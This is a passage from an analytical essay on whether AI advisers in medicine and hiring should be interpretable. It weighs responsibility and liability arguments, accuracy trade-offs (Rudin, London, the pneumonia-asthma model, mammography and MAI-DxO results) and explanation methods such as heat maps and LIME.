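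Herbert's position is worse when the system disagrees with him. Suppose he has read the applications and put April in his top three, for good but inconclusive reasons, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues consider his choice arbitrary whether he follows the system or his own judgment. They conclude that unexplained advice is pointless when it agrees with the human's view, and that it undermines the human's ability to decide responsibly when it contradicts a view held on inconclusive grounds.

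Baum and colleagues give the strongest philosophical argument for premises 2 and 3, because they identify when the responsible person needs the reasons. Their argument does not support the strict form of the requirement, since they would accept a short explanation of an opaque model if it named the information that actually led to the output. They also limit their argument to moral responsibility and leave open whether it applies to legal liability.

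### Crumple zones and liability sinks

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human when a complex automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, but early newspaper reports mainly blamed human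 error.

The operators could control the pumps but lacked the knowledge to control them well, largely because of other people's choices. Elish mostly discusses how the press and official reports assigned blame, so her examples show how unfair blame arises, not how often courts impose it. The accident is also imperfect evidence for interpretability, because a direct water gauge alone might have prevented the mistake, and the operators could have used it without understanding how the automatic controls worked.

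Lawton and colleagues apply the idea to medicine and call the doctor a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws heat out of a machine. In the usual arrangement, the doctor can only accept an AI recommendation or replace it with their own decision. Deciding first and then consulting the AI doesn't solve the problem, because the doctor faces the same choice whenever the AI disagrees. If the patient sues, the doctor is also an easier target than the software company, because proving that software was defective is expensive and difficult.

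As well as facing possible damages, some doctors develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress after a serious error. Lawton and colleagues note that doctors often cope by learning from the mistake, and ask how they could do so when nobody understands how the AI made it. Their article is a commentary and includes no data on how often doctors have paid damages for an AI system's errors.

### The Oracle and the AI Colleague

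*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple mathematical model to argue that liability for unexplained advice gives doctors bad incentives. It compares an "Oracle", which gives a diagnosis without reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which explains its diagnosis as well as a doctor would.

A doctor who follows a wrong Oracle can partly blame the manufacturer, and can argue that reaching the same conclusion as the machine shows that they were not careless. A doctor who rejects a correct Oracle bears the whole liability. Let p be the probability that the Oracle is right, L the cost of full liability and X the cost of shared liability, which is at most L. The expected cost of following the Oracle is (1 − p)X, and the expected cost of rejecting it is pL. Following is therefore cheaper whenever

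p > X / (X + L).

If the doctor bears half the liability, X is L/2 and the threshold is one third. Doctors who care only about liability would then follow a system that is wrong more often than right. Wei and colleagues regard this as a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors act to avoid lawsuits rather than to help the patient.

With the AI Colleague, the doctor is fully liable for following wrong advice, because the explanation should have revealed the error. Doctors now have a reason to assess the advice themselves, provided they are diligent enough. Wei and colleagues score diligence, k, and explainability, E, from 0 to 1, and find that independent assessment is the better strategy when

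k > (1 − pE) / [(1 − p)E + 1 − pE].

For a system that is right 70% of the time, the threshold is 0.5 if explanations are perfect (E = 1) and about 0.81 if E = 0.5. Better explanations therefore make it worthwhile for less diligent doctors to think for themselves.

The model's payoffs are hypothetical and do not match the American rules that Price and colleagues describe, under which a doctor who rejects correct but unusual advice and gives usual care is not liable. The model also assumes premise 4, that explanations help doctors detect errors, and that errors get easier to detect as the system gets more accurate. The opposite of this last assumption seems at least as likely, since the few errors a very accurate system makes may be the most convincing ones.

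The AI Colleague increases the doctor's liability and reduces the manufacturer's, which Wei and colleagues say is why manufacturers should want explainability. This shift is fair if doctors can use the explanations. If they can't, they take on all the added liability without any better chance of avoiding the error, and the explanation makes them more of a liability sink. Wei and colleagues would return liability to the manufacturer when an explanation misrepresents what the system did, but that would not protect doctors when an explanation is faithful but useless.

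### Whether known reliability is enough

The main objection to premises 2 and 3 is that people can rely on something they don't understand if they know it is reliable. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this view, computational reliabilism. They argue that evidence that an opaque algorithm is reliable can justify a doctor in believing its output, but accept that this does not by itself justify acting on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the argument compelling but stress that a justified belief may not be enough to justify an action. The chest-pain doctor may be justified in believing that the patient is probably at low risk, and still be wrong to send the patient home if the small remaining risk is of a fatal heart attack.

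Mishra offers a more practical version of the objection. A doctor who disagrees with an AI adviser should ask how accurate each of them is in cases like this one, and how much weight the adviser's view deserves as a result. The figures should come from the narrowest group of similar patients for which anyone has measured accuracy.

Suppose that a diagnosis has two possible answers, that the doctor is right 80% of the time and the adviser 90%, and that their errors are independent. Both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%, so when they agree they are right about 97% of the time. They disagree in the remaining 26%:

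- adviser right, doctor wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%
- doctor right, adviser wrong: 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%

The adviser is therefore right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or about 69%. If the adviser's accuracy falls to 70% in patients with kidney disease and the doctor's stays the same, then by the same calculation the doctor is right in about 63% of disagreements over those patients.

The example answers much of Baum and colleagues' dilemma. Agreement is useful because it raises the doctor's confidence from 80% to 97%. When the doctor and the adviser disagree, the doctor can use their track records to judge which of them is more likely to be right, without knowing how the adviser works, so the choice need not be arbitrary. The doctor should also consider how harmful each mistake would be. Even if the adviser is probably right that the patient can go home, a 31% chance that it is wrong is a strong reason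 to keep the patient in.

Baum and colleagues concede that track records sometimes help, but reply that the human and the system may have equally good records, which give no reason to favour either, and that some tasks don't produce a usable record. A company, for example, rarely learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done, whereas a hospital eventually learns about most missed heart attacks. It is also a strong assumption that the human's and the system's errors are independent, since a doctor and an AI adviser that use the same misleading test result may make the same mistake.

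They also disagree about bias. Mishra argues that developers can detect discrimination by comparing a system's error rates across groups, and that explanations are necessary only if they lead to better results than other methods. Baum and colleagues reply that developers often have no data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, and that good overall statistics can hide bias against a small group. Which of them is right depends on the data that a system's testers have. Mishra's position is difficult to defend for hiring but easy to defend for a common disease with a clear outcome.

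### Clinical guidelines and automated decisions

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether medical AI has to be explainable. They conclude that the arguments so far do not show that it does. They compare AI advice with clinical guidelines, in which about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence. Doctors follow, adapt or depart from guidelines according to the patient, and Blackman and Veerapen think doctors can treat an opaque model's output the same way. They consider guidelines a better comparison than magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), because the radiologists who interpret MRI scans understand the physics.

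The comparison between guidelines and opaque models is weaker than it looks, because any doctor can read a guideline's rule and see how it applies to the patient, even if the evidence for it is poor. If a guideline recommends discharge for a low HEART score, the doctor can check whether the score took account of the worrying description of the pain. The doctor can't see how an opaque model reached this patient's result, although the evidence for the model may be excellent. Doctors' use of guidelines therefore shows that they can responsibly follow a weakly supported rule they can see, but not that they can do the same with a well-tested rule they can't see.

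Blackman and Veerapen's second point is stronger. They find that many critics confuse unexplained advice with automated decisions, or write as if a doctor who uses AI uses nothing else. They agree that opaque systems should not make medical decisions alone, but argue that this is no objection to using them for advice. A doctor can weigh the AI's output against other information, and one who has none couldn't assess an explanation anyway.

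That argument leaves out the doctors in between, who know enough to have doubts but not enough to settle them. Herbert is in this position when he disagrees with the ranking, and so is the chest-pain doctor. An explanation would be most likely to help doctors like these. Whether a machine is advising or deciding also depends on working conditions. In the clinic that Giorgetti and colleagues imagine, doctors formally receive advice but have so little time to evaluate it that they mostly approve the machine's decisions.

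### Changing liability instead of the model

If it is unfair to blame doctors for errors they can't detect, the law could stop blaming them. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal for doctors and software companies to share the risk through insurance, and Baum and colleagues accept that strict liability might fill some gaps that moral responsibility leaves. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* quotes the philosopher Santoni de Sio, who considers explainability neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps.

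This objection exposes a weakness in the argument from responsibility. Under premises 1 to 3, if the law holds people liable for acting on advice, they must have access to the basis for that advice. A legislature could comply by giving them access or by removing the liability, and the premises provide no reason to prefer giving access.

Defenders of a requirement can reply that shifting liability does not prevent the error. The patient still has the heart attack, and the doctor may still feel responsible for it. A doctor with no liability also has less reason to check the advice. Besides money, April wants someone to acknowledge what happened to her. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* treats responsibility this way, as being answerable to the people a decision affects. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*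 partly disagrees with Santoni de Sio, arguing that people who use AI advice often need the system's reasons before they can be responsible for what they do.

These replies give good reasons to want explanations, but most of them concern the interests of patients and applicants rather than the unfairness to the doctor that the argument started from.

### A laboratory test, a hunch and an average

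Doctors rely on the troponin test even though they can't explain an individual result, and hardly anyone thinks it unfair to hold them responsible for using it. They know what the test measures and what can distort it, and they can repeat it or compare the result with the ECG. So premise 3 is false as a general claim, because people can sometimes tell that a result is wrong without being able to see how it was produced.

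Giorgetti and colleagues observe that a test such as an X-ray or an ECG records the patient's condition and leaves the doctor to interpret it, whereas an AI adviser combines such records with medical knowledge and recommends what to do. The Tainan system has already used the troponin result, so a doctor who treats a normal troponin and a "low risk" rating as two separate reassurances may be counting the same evidence twice, and can't tell how much the two overlap. The comparison with a test works better for advisers with a narrow output. Lawton and colleagues suggest that AI systems could predict what would happen under each treatment without recommending one, which would leave the doctor a more familiar task.

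Now suppose the doctor phones an experienced cardiologist, who says, "Keep him in. I can't tell you why, but I don't like it." The doctor could reasonably comply. On Mishra's account, the cardiologist's opinion is evidence about the doctor's own reliability and counts even without reasons. Some critics therefore say that demanding reasons from a machine is a double standard. But the doctor can ask the cardiologist questions, such as whether the description of the pain affected the judgement, and the cardiologist would normally share responsibility for the advice. The doctor can't question an opaque model in this way, and its maker is hard to sue.

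A doctor can follow a hunch or an opaque adviser much more readily when it recommends caution, because a mistaken warning takes up a hospital bed unnecessarily, while a mistaken reassurance could kill the patient. The "low risk" rating is a reassurance, so it is harder to justify following without an explanation.

The hardest case is when an adviser that is usually right is wrong about a particular patient. Fewer than 1 in 500 of the patients whom the Tainan system rated low risk were having heart attacks. A doctor who has read the study knows that a low-risk rating is reliable, but not which of the patients who receive it are having heart attacks. Premise 2 requires the doctor to be able to identify those patients.

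Negligence law blames doctors only for carelessness, so a fair chance means being able to recognise the available warning signs. This takes more than knowing an average but less than premise 2 requires. Premise 2 would be correct if the law blamed doctors for every exception, but then even an interpretable model might not satisfy it, because some heart attacks leave no sign in the data. Doctors can see some warning signs without looking inside the model, such as poor kidney function or a worrying description of the pain. If there is no such sign and the doctor discharges the patient, it would be unfair to blame the doctor for the heart attack, whether or not the model was interpretable.

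Other warning signs are visible only in the system's reasons. Herbert could study the hiring system's accuracy, its intended use and its list of inputs without finding anything wrong with April's ranking. He would become suspicious only if he learned that her college and postcode had determined it.

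## What an interpretability requirement would cost in accuracy

Requiring AI advisers to give people like Herbert the reasons behind their advice may reduce accuracy. If the most accurate adviser for a task is opaque, the rule excludes it, and in medicine patients bear most of the loss. According to Premise 5, the gain from having reasons outweighs any loss of accuracy. That depends on how much less accurate interpretable models are, and on whether the people who use them make up the difference.

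### London's case for accuracy

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that a general interpretability requirement in medicine is unfounded and could harm patients. He writes that people expect experts to explain themselves because some experts can. A structural engineer, for example, can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers understand the forces on it well enough to calculate them. Medicine rarely has such complete knowledge of causes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Evidence that the drugs worked justified prescribing them even without a theory of how they did.

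Doctors have also relied on plausible theories that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those people were developing lung cancer and dying at a higher rate than the control group.

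London concludes that testing matters more than explanation. If a hospital picks a less accurate model because its doctors can follow it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't need. Without concrete assurance of a benefit that offsets these risks, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". London also thinks people who can read the associations in an interpretable model may mistake them for causes, and then use the model for decisions nobody has tested it on.

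He would instead treat an AI adviser somewhat like a drug, which has a list of approved uses. Developers would validate the system for specific tasks on several datasets and look for conditions that make it inaccurate. Before hospitals adopted it, researchers would compare it with usual care in trials that measure patients' health. Hospitals would use it only for the validated tasks and would keep checking its accuracy.

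Aspirin is only partly comparable to an opaque adviser. Doctors a hundred years ago didn't know how aspirin relieved pain, but they knew they were giving it to a particular patient because he had a headache, whereas a doctor with an opaque adviser doesn't know why it rated a particular patient low risk. Radical mastectomy is the better example, because it shows that a whole profession can believe a false explanation.

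London objects to giving up accuracy without a benefit in return, so his argument might not rule out an interpretability requirement if interpretable models were just as accurate, or if doctors who used them made fewer mistakes overall.

### Whether machines face a double standard

London adds that a doctor's judgement often rests on associations that nobody else can inspect. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) make this the main point of *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They review evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent, and worry that critics overestimate how transparent people are and so hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard.

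In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the double standard argument, which he restates as two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the demand for more transparent AI is mistaken. Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describing two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

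The second premise is easier to attack. A hospital can often choose between models, though it can't redesign a cardiologist's brain. If two models are equally accurate and only one is interpretable, the opacity of cardiologists is no reason to buy the opaque model. A widely sold adviser also repeats the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a cardiologist's blind spot affects only that cardiologist's patients.

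London points out that researchers can measure and improve a computer system's reliability much more easily than a doctor's. That partly makes up for the system's lack of reasons for its advice. The charge of a double standard is therefore strongest where transparency reduces accuracy.

### Why a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables of measurements such as age, blood pressure or number of previous arrests. She argues that complex methods such as neural networks often do no better on such data than much simpler ones, once analysts have prepared the data well.

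One of Rudin's examples is a 2018 FICO competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict who would default on credit and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and she reports that the interpretable models performed as well as the explained black boxes. The organisers had not expected an accurate interpretable model to be possible.

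Another comes from criminal justice. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with only three rules, which predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if that person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had similar error rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Long forms also invite typing errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the share of forms with at least one error is

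1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%.

COMPAS is a weak benchmark, however. Experts designed it without machine learning, so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match a neural network. Rudin has better evidence from two studies, which found standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones about equally accurate at predicting reoffending.

CORELS also shows how a designer can put a price on simplicity. It looks for the list of rules that minimises

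(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. A smaller λ allows longer lists that fit the data better.

Theory gives a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect". *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out conditions under which some of these models must be simple. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error on the training data falls below a chosen threshold. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains the argument, which assumes that every complex model has a simpler one within some small distance δ, where distance measures how much two models differ. If balls of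 radius δ are packed into the Rashomon set without overlapping, each ball contains at least one simple model, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls. The larger the set, the greater the number of accurate simple models to choose from.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise creates a large set of models that perform about equally well. Two patients can have identical measurements even though only one dies, so no model can predict perfectly. Very flexible models then pick up chance patterns and do worse on new patients, which forces developers to use less flexible ones. A larger share of these less flexible models perform about equally well. Rudin concludes that for most noisy problems with tabular data, very simple models perform similarly to complicated black boxes.

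The theory shows that an accurate simple model probably exists, but it doesn't show that a hospital or vendor will find it. Rudin acknowledges that the search can be computationally hard and requires knowledge of the field, and that many organisations have nobody trained to do it. Even a small loss of accuracy can also matter. In the Tainan study, one percentage point of the 203 heart-attack patients is about two people.

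*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the rule of thumb that if many different kinds of model perform similarly on the same data, a simple one can probably do as well. The Tainan data look less promising by this test, since the neural networks missed far fewer heart attacks than the logistic regressions. But logistic regression doesn't represent interpretable models well. It makes the risk score change by the same amount for each extra year of age, and Rudin knows of no healthcare model for which that would be appropriate. A *generalised additive model* replaces each straight line with a curve, which a doctor can still read. Until someone trains such a model on the Tainan data, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to interpretability rather than to the use of straight lines.

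Interpretability can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records dating back to the nineteenth century. Performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms. The larger gains came when power engineers read the simple models, noticed problems in the data and helped the team correct them.

### Scans and free text

The argument from noise doesn't apply to every kind of data. Rudin notes that if a photograph contains a chair, it always contains a chair, so a model flexible enough to recognise chairs can be nearly perfect. Very complex neural networks now dominate image recognition and language for this reason. Medical scans probably fall in between, because a tumour is either present or absent but may not be visible.

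Rudin disputes that image recognition requires a black box. She describes a network, by Chen, Li and colleagues, that identifies bird species by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might separately match the bird's head and throat to those of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It then adds up the similarities, giving some more weight than others, and chooses the species with the highest total. The matches are part of the calculation, not a post hoc explanation. The network was about as accurate as the black box from which the researchers built it.

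A network like this for scans could show a radiologist that it had matched a shadow to a known tumour, and the radiologist could disagree. But a neural network would still compute the similarity, so the radiologist couldn't see why the two images counted as alike. The design would much more easily meet a requirement that the responsible person understand the basis of the advice than a strict requirement that the whole model be interpretable. Its success at identifying birds also doesn't guarantee that it would work for tumours.

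Free text presents a similar difficulty. The New York records included notes that dispatchers had typed, and the team still built simple models by reducing the messy records to a few meaningful factors. This is feasible when analysts know roughly what to look for, but much harder when the adviser has to interpret whatever a patient says and choose among thousands of possible diagnoses.

### Asthma and pneumonia

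Both sides of the debate cite the pneumonia model that Selbst discusses, in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives its history. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a less accurate system that learned readable rules revealed the asthma pattern. The pattern arose because hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that was keeping these patients alive.

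The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team therefore used logistic regression instead.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the original datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, and trained an additive model that also allows for pairs of factors:

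score = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one factor, such as age, raises or lowers the score. Each fⱼₖ is a coloured grid that does the same for two factors together. The model consists of 56 curves and grids. The formula from the Tainan models converts the total score into a probability of death. An average patient has a score of about −2.2, or a 10% risk. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises that patient's risk to at least about 23%.

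The table compares models by AUC, which is the probability that a model estimates a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than for one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
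| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

London writes that the asthma problem led Caruana and colleagues to prefer less accurate but more transparent models. This fairly describes the decision in the 1990s. On another of the original datasets, the researchers gave up a neural network with an AUC of 0.86 for a logistic regression with 0.77. London's description doesn't fit the newer model, the additive model with pairs. On the dataset in the table, the old neural network beat logistic regression by about 0.02, so its AUC was roughly 0.86, almost the same as the newer model's. The newer model also predicted death better than both opaque methods in the table, and predicted return to hospital practically as well as the better of them.

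London's other, stronger argument is that the model was not biased if its task was to predict who would die under usual care, because patients with asthma really did die less often. He argues that it was the wrong model for deciding who should receive care. Caruana (2022) largely agrees, and considers the original model suitable for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

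They differ over how to prevent the mistake. London would restrict the model to the task researchers had validated it for. That would protect patients with asthma only if hospitals noticed that predicting deaths and deciding admissions are different tasks. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the difference, because the patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so the asthma pattern would make the predictions more accurate. Directly testing the admission decision would mean sending patients with asthma home and counting how many died, which no ethics committee would allow. The team could repair the additive model by deleting or redrawing its asthma curve. This might well lower the AUC on the old data while making the model safer, so a drop in measured accuracy doesn't always harm patients.

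The additive model also revealed problems that the earlier team had missed. It associated a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease with a lower risk of death, probably because these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports the same association for heart disease and says the old neural network had probably learned some of these patterns without anyone knowing.

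But the people who benefited from interpretability here were developers, who had time to study 56 graphs and question what they found, which a doctor on a busy shift does not. The model for predicting return to hospital has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read, although Caruana and colleagues show that the few terms that matter most for a patient can be listed in order. The case is therefore good evidence for letting developers and reviewers inspect a model before hospitals use it, but weaker evidence that the responsible person must be able to understand it.

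### How the doctor and the adviser perform together

London compares the accuracy of models, but patients' outcomes depend on how doctors use the advice. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue that a less accurate but interpretable model may therefore lead to better outcomes, and that always putting accuracy first may be a lethal prejudice too.

One reason Hatherley and colleagues give is that doctors sometimes reject good advice. People who show *algorithm aversion* keep overriding a system even after seeing it perform well. According to the research they cite, this is most common among experts, after the system has made a visible mistake, and when the system seems opaque. If doctors ignore an accurate black box but follow a slightly less accurate model that they understand, the less accurate model will help more patients.

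Accuracy may also matter less for some uses than for others. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted an AI system only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves. One said that such a system "doesn't have to be very accurate". This is plausible for false alarms, which a pathologist can dismiss after a look, but less so for suspicious areas the system misses.

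The RAPIDxAI trial supports Hatherley and colleagues' general point that good advice does not automatically improve health, because the AI advice changed what doctors did but hardly changed patients' outcomes. But Hatherley and colleagues cite no trial in which an interpretable model led to better health than a more accurate opaque one. They claim only that this could happen, and they accept that opaque systems may bring substantial benefits.

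Their argument about doctors' preferences also gives weak support to a legal requirement. If doctors refuse to use systems that aren't interpretable, makers already have a commercial reason to build interpretable ones. A rule would matter mainly where doctors or hospitals would otherwise choose an opaque system. Patients may want the opaque system too. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study with two citizens' juries, whose members were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

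### Recent results in breast screening and diagnosis

The best recent evidence that an AI adviser can help doctors find disease comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomized 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In AI-supported screening, an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the system as Transpara, a commercial product.

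Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. Gommers and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a scan has missed them. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

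The reported rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the trial does not show how many of these would have harmed the women if left undetected. Even so, it measures how radiologists and AI perform together, which is what Hatherley and colleagues say matters.

Microsoft's study of diagnosis, published in *Science* in October 2026, shows a much larger gap. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. According to Park's (2026) report for the Korean outlet iNews24, the system was right in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians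 were right in 36% with textbooks and the internet, and in 22% without them. On a set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The physicians worked alone, though hospitals would normally send cases this hard to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health. Because the study compared the system alone with doctors alone, it did not test the system as an adviser and can't show how often a doctor would accept its correct diagnoses or notice its wrong ones.

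Neither study compared an opaque model with an interpretable one, so neither measures how much accuracy an interpretability requirement would sacrifice. A third group in the Swedish trial, using an interpretable system to read scans, might have done as well as the second or no better than the first. The results do show what could be lost if no good interpretable model exists. A hospital that couldn't use an opaque model to predict death from pneumonia could switch to an additive model and lose almost no accuracy, but open-ended diagnosis has no such substitute. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, says that much of MAI-DxO's improvement comes from the stronger language models underneath it, whose workings nobody can trace. Under a strict requirement, doctors would lose MAI-DxO and whatever advantage it gave them.

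A strict requirement is therefore likely to reduce accuracy only slightly when the data are tables of measurements, but greatly when the adviser works from scans or free text. Rudin proposes a rule that allows for this difference by banning black boxes, for certain high-stakes decisions, only if an interpretable model performs equally well. Such a rule would cause almost no loss of accuracy, provided that someone had looked properly for an interpretable model.

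### A worked example

How much better would doctors have to be at catching errors for a less accurate interpretable adviser to be worth using? Suppose an adviser looks for a serious disease in patients who have it, and let

- s be the share of cases the adviser finds (its sensitivity),
- o the share of its correct findings that doctors override, and
- c the share of its misses that doctors catch.

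Patients go undiagnosed if the adviser finds the disease and the doctor overrides it, or if the adviser misses it and the doctor does too:

share of cases missed = s × o + (1 − s)(1 − c).

In this example with invented numbers, 1,000 patients have a disease. An opaque adviser finds 90% of them, or 900, but doctors override 5% of those correct findings, or 45. The adviser misses the other 100, and doctors catch 20% of those, leaving 80. In total, 125 patients, or 12.5%, go undiagnosed.

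An interpretable adviser finds 85%, and doctors override the same 5% of its correct findings. The share missed is now

0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × (1 − c) = 0.0425 + 0.15(1 − c),

which is below 0.125 only if c is above 45%. Doctors would have to catch more than twice as large a share of the misses as they did with the opaque adviser to make up for five percentage points of sensitivity.

The threshold changes quickly with the assumptions:

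| Interpretable adviser | Doctors must catch more than |
|---|---|
| s = 0.85, o = 0.05 | 45% of its misses |
| s = 0.89, o = 0.05 | 27% |
| s = 0.85, o = 0.01 | 22% |

In the second row, the interpretable adviser is almost as accurate as the opaque one, as Rudin would expect when the data are tables of measurements. In the third, doctors trust the interpretable adviser more and override fewer of its correct findings, as Hatherley and colleagues would expect. Overriding has a large effect because a good adviser is right much more often than it is wrong. At a sensitivity of 90%, lowering the share of correct findings that doctors override by one percentage point saves as many patients as raising the share of misses they catch by nine points. If doctors overrode 15% of the opaque adviser's correct findings and only 5% of the interpretable one's, the interpretable adviser would save more patients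 even if doctors caught none of its misses.

The Tainan figures can replace some of the invented ones. The neural networks flagged 191 of 203 heart attacks and the logistic regressions flagged 164. If doctors overrode 5% of correct flags from either and caught 20% of the networks' misses, they would need to catch about 72% of the regressions' misses to do equally well. The most dangerous error is placing a heart-attack patient in the low-risk group, which the networks did 5 times and the regressions 7 times. If only that error counts, the share of the regressions' misses that doctors would need to catch falls to about 41%.

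Realistic values for o and c have to come from experiments with people who receive both good and bad advice. The two can change together, because an explanation that persuades doctors to accept correct findings may also persuade them to accept wrong reassurances. The formula also leaves out false alarms. A doctor could catch every heart attack the adviser missed by admitting every patient it rated low risk, but the hospital would need a bed for each of them.

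## Whether explanations show how the system reached its advice

An explanation can help a doctor catch an adviser's misses only if it describes the adviser accurately and the doctor can use it. Premise 4, that interpretability gives the responsible person usable access, depends on both conditions. An interpretable model easily meets the first, because a doctor who adds up a HEART score sees the calculation itself. This is a large part of Rudin's case for such models. An opaque model needs a separate explanation, which may be false, or may be true without answering the doctor's question.

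### Heat maps

A heat map colours a scan to show which areas most affected a neural network's output. One common method works as follows:

1. The network gives the scan a score, such as 0.9 for pneumonia.
2. Software calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
3. The software colours the pixels with the largest effects and lays the colours over the scan.

Another method covers one patch of the scan at a time, reruns the network and records how far the score falls. The two maps can differ because brightening a pixel slightly can affect the score differently from hiding a whole patch.

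A heat map shows a radiologist which areas of an image most affected the network's score. If the brightest area is a printed label in the corner of the image, the network is probably relying on something irrelevant. But if the brightest area is the lower left lung, the radiologist can't tell whether the network responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or a wire lying on the patient's chest. If a nodule has no colour, it had little effect on the score, but the map doesn't show whether the network failed to detect it or classed it as harmless.

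A simple test of a heat-map method is to replace everything the network has learned with random numbers and make the map again. If the new map looks much the same, it reflects the outlines in the image rather than what the network learned about pneumonia.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, builds a simple imitation of the opaque model that only has to work for patients similar to the one in question. The software makes many variations of the patient's record by changing some of the entries, and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the outputs of the opaque model f. It chooses the g that minimises

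Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + (a penalty for complexity),

where z is a variation of the record and π(z) is larger the more z resembles the real patient. The weights in the sum are the explanation.

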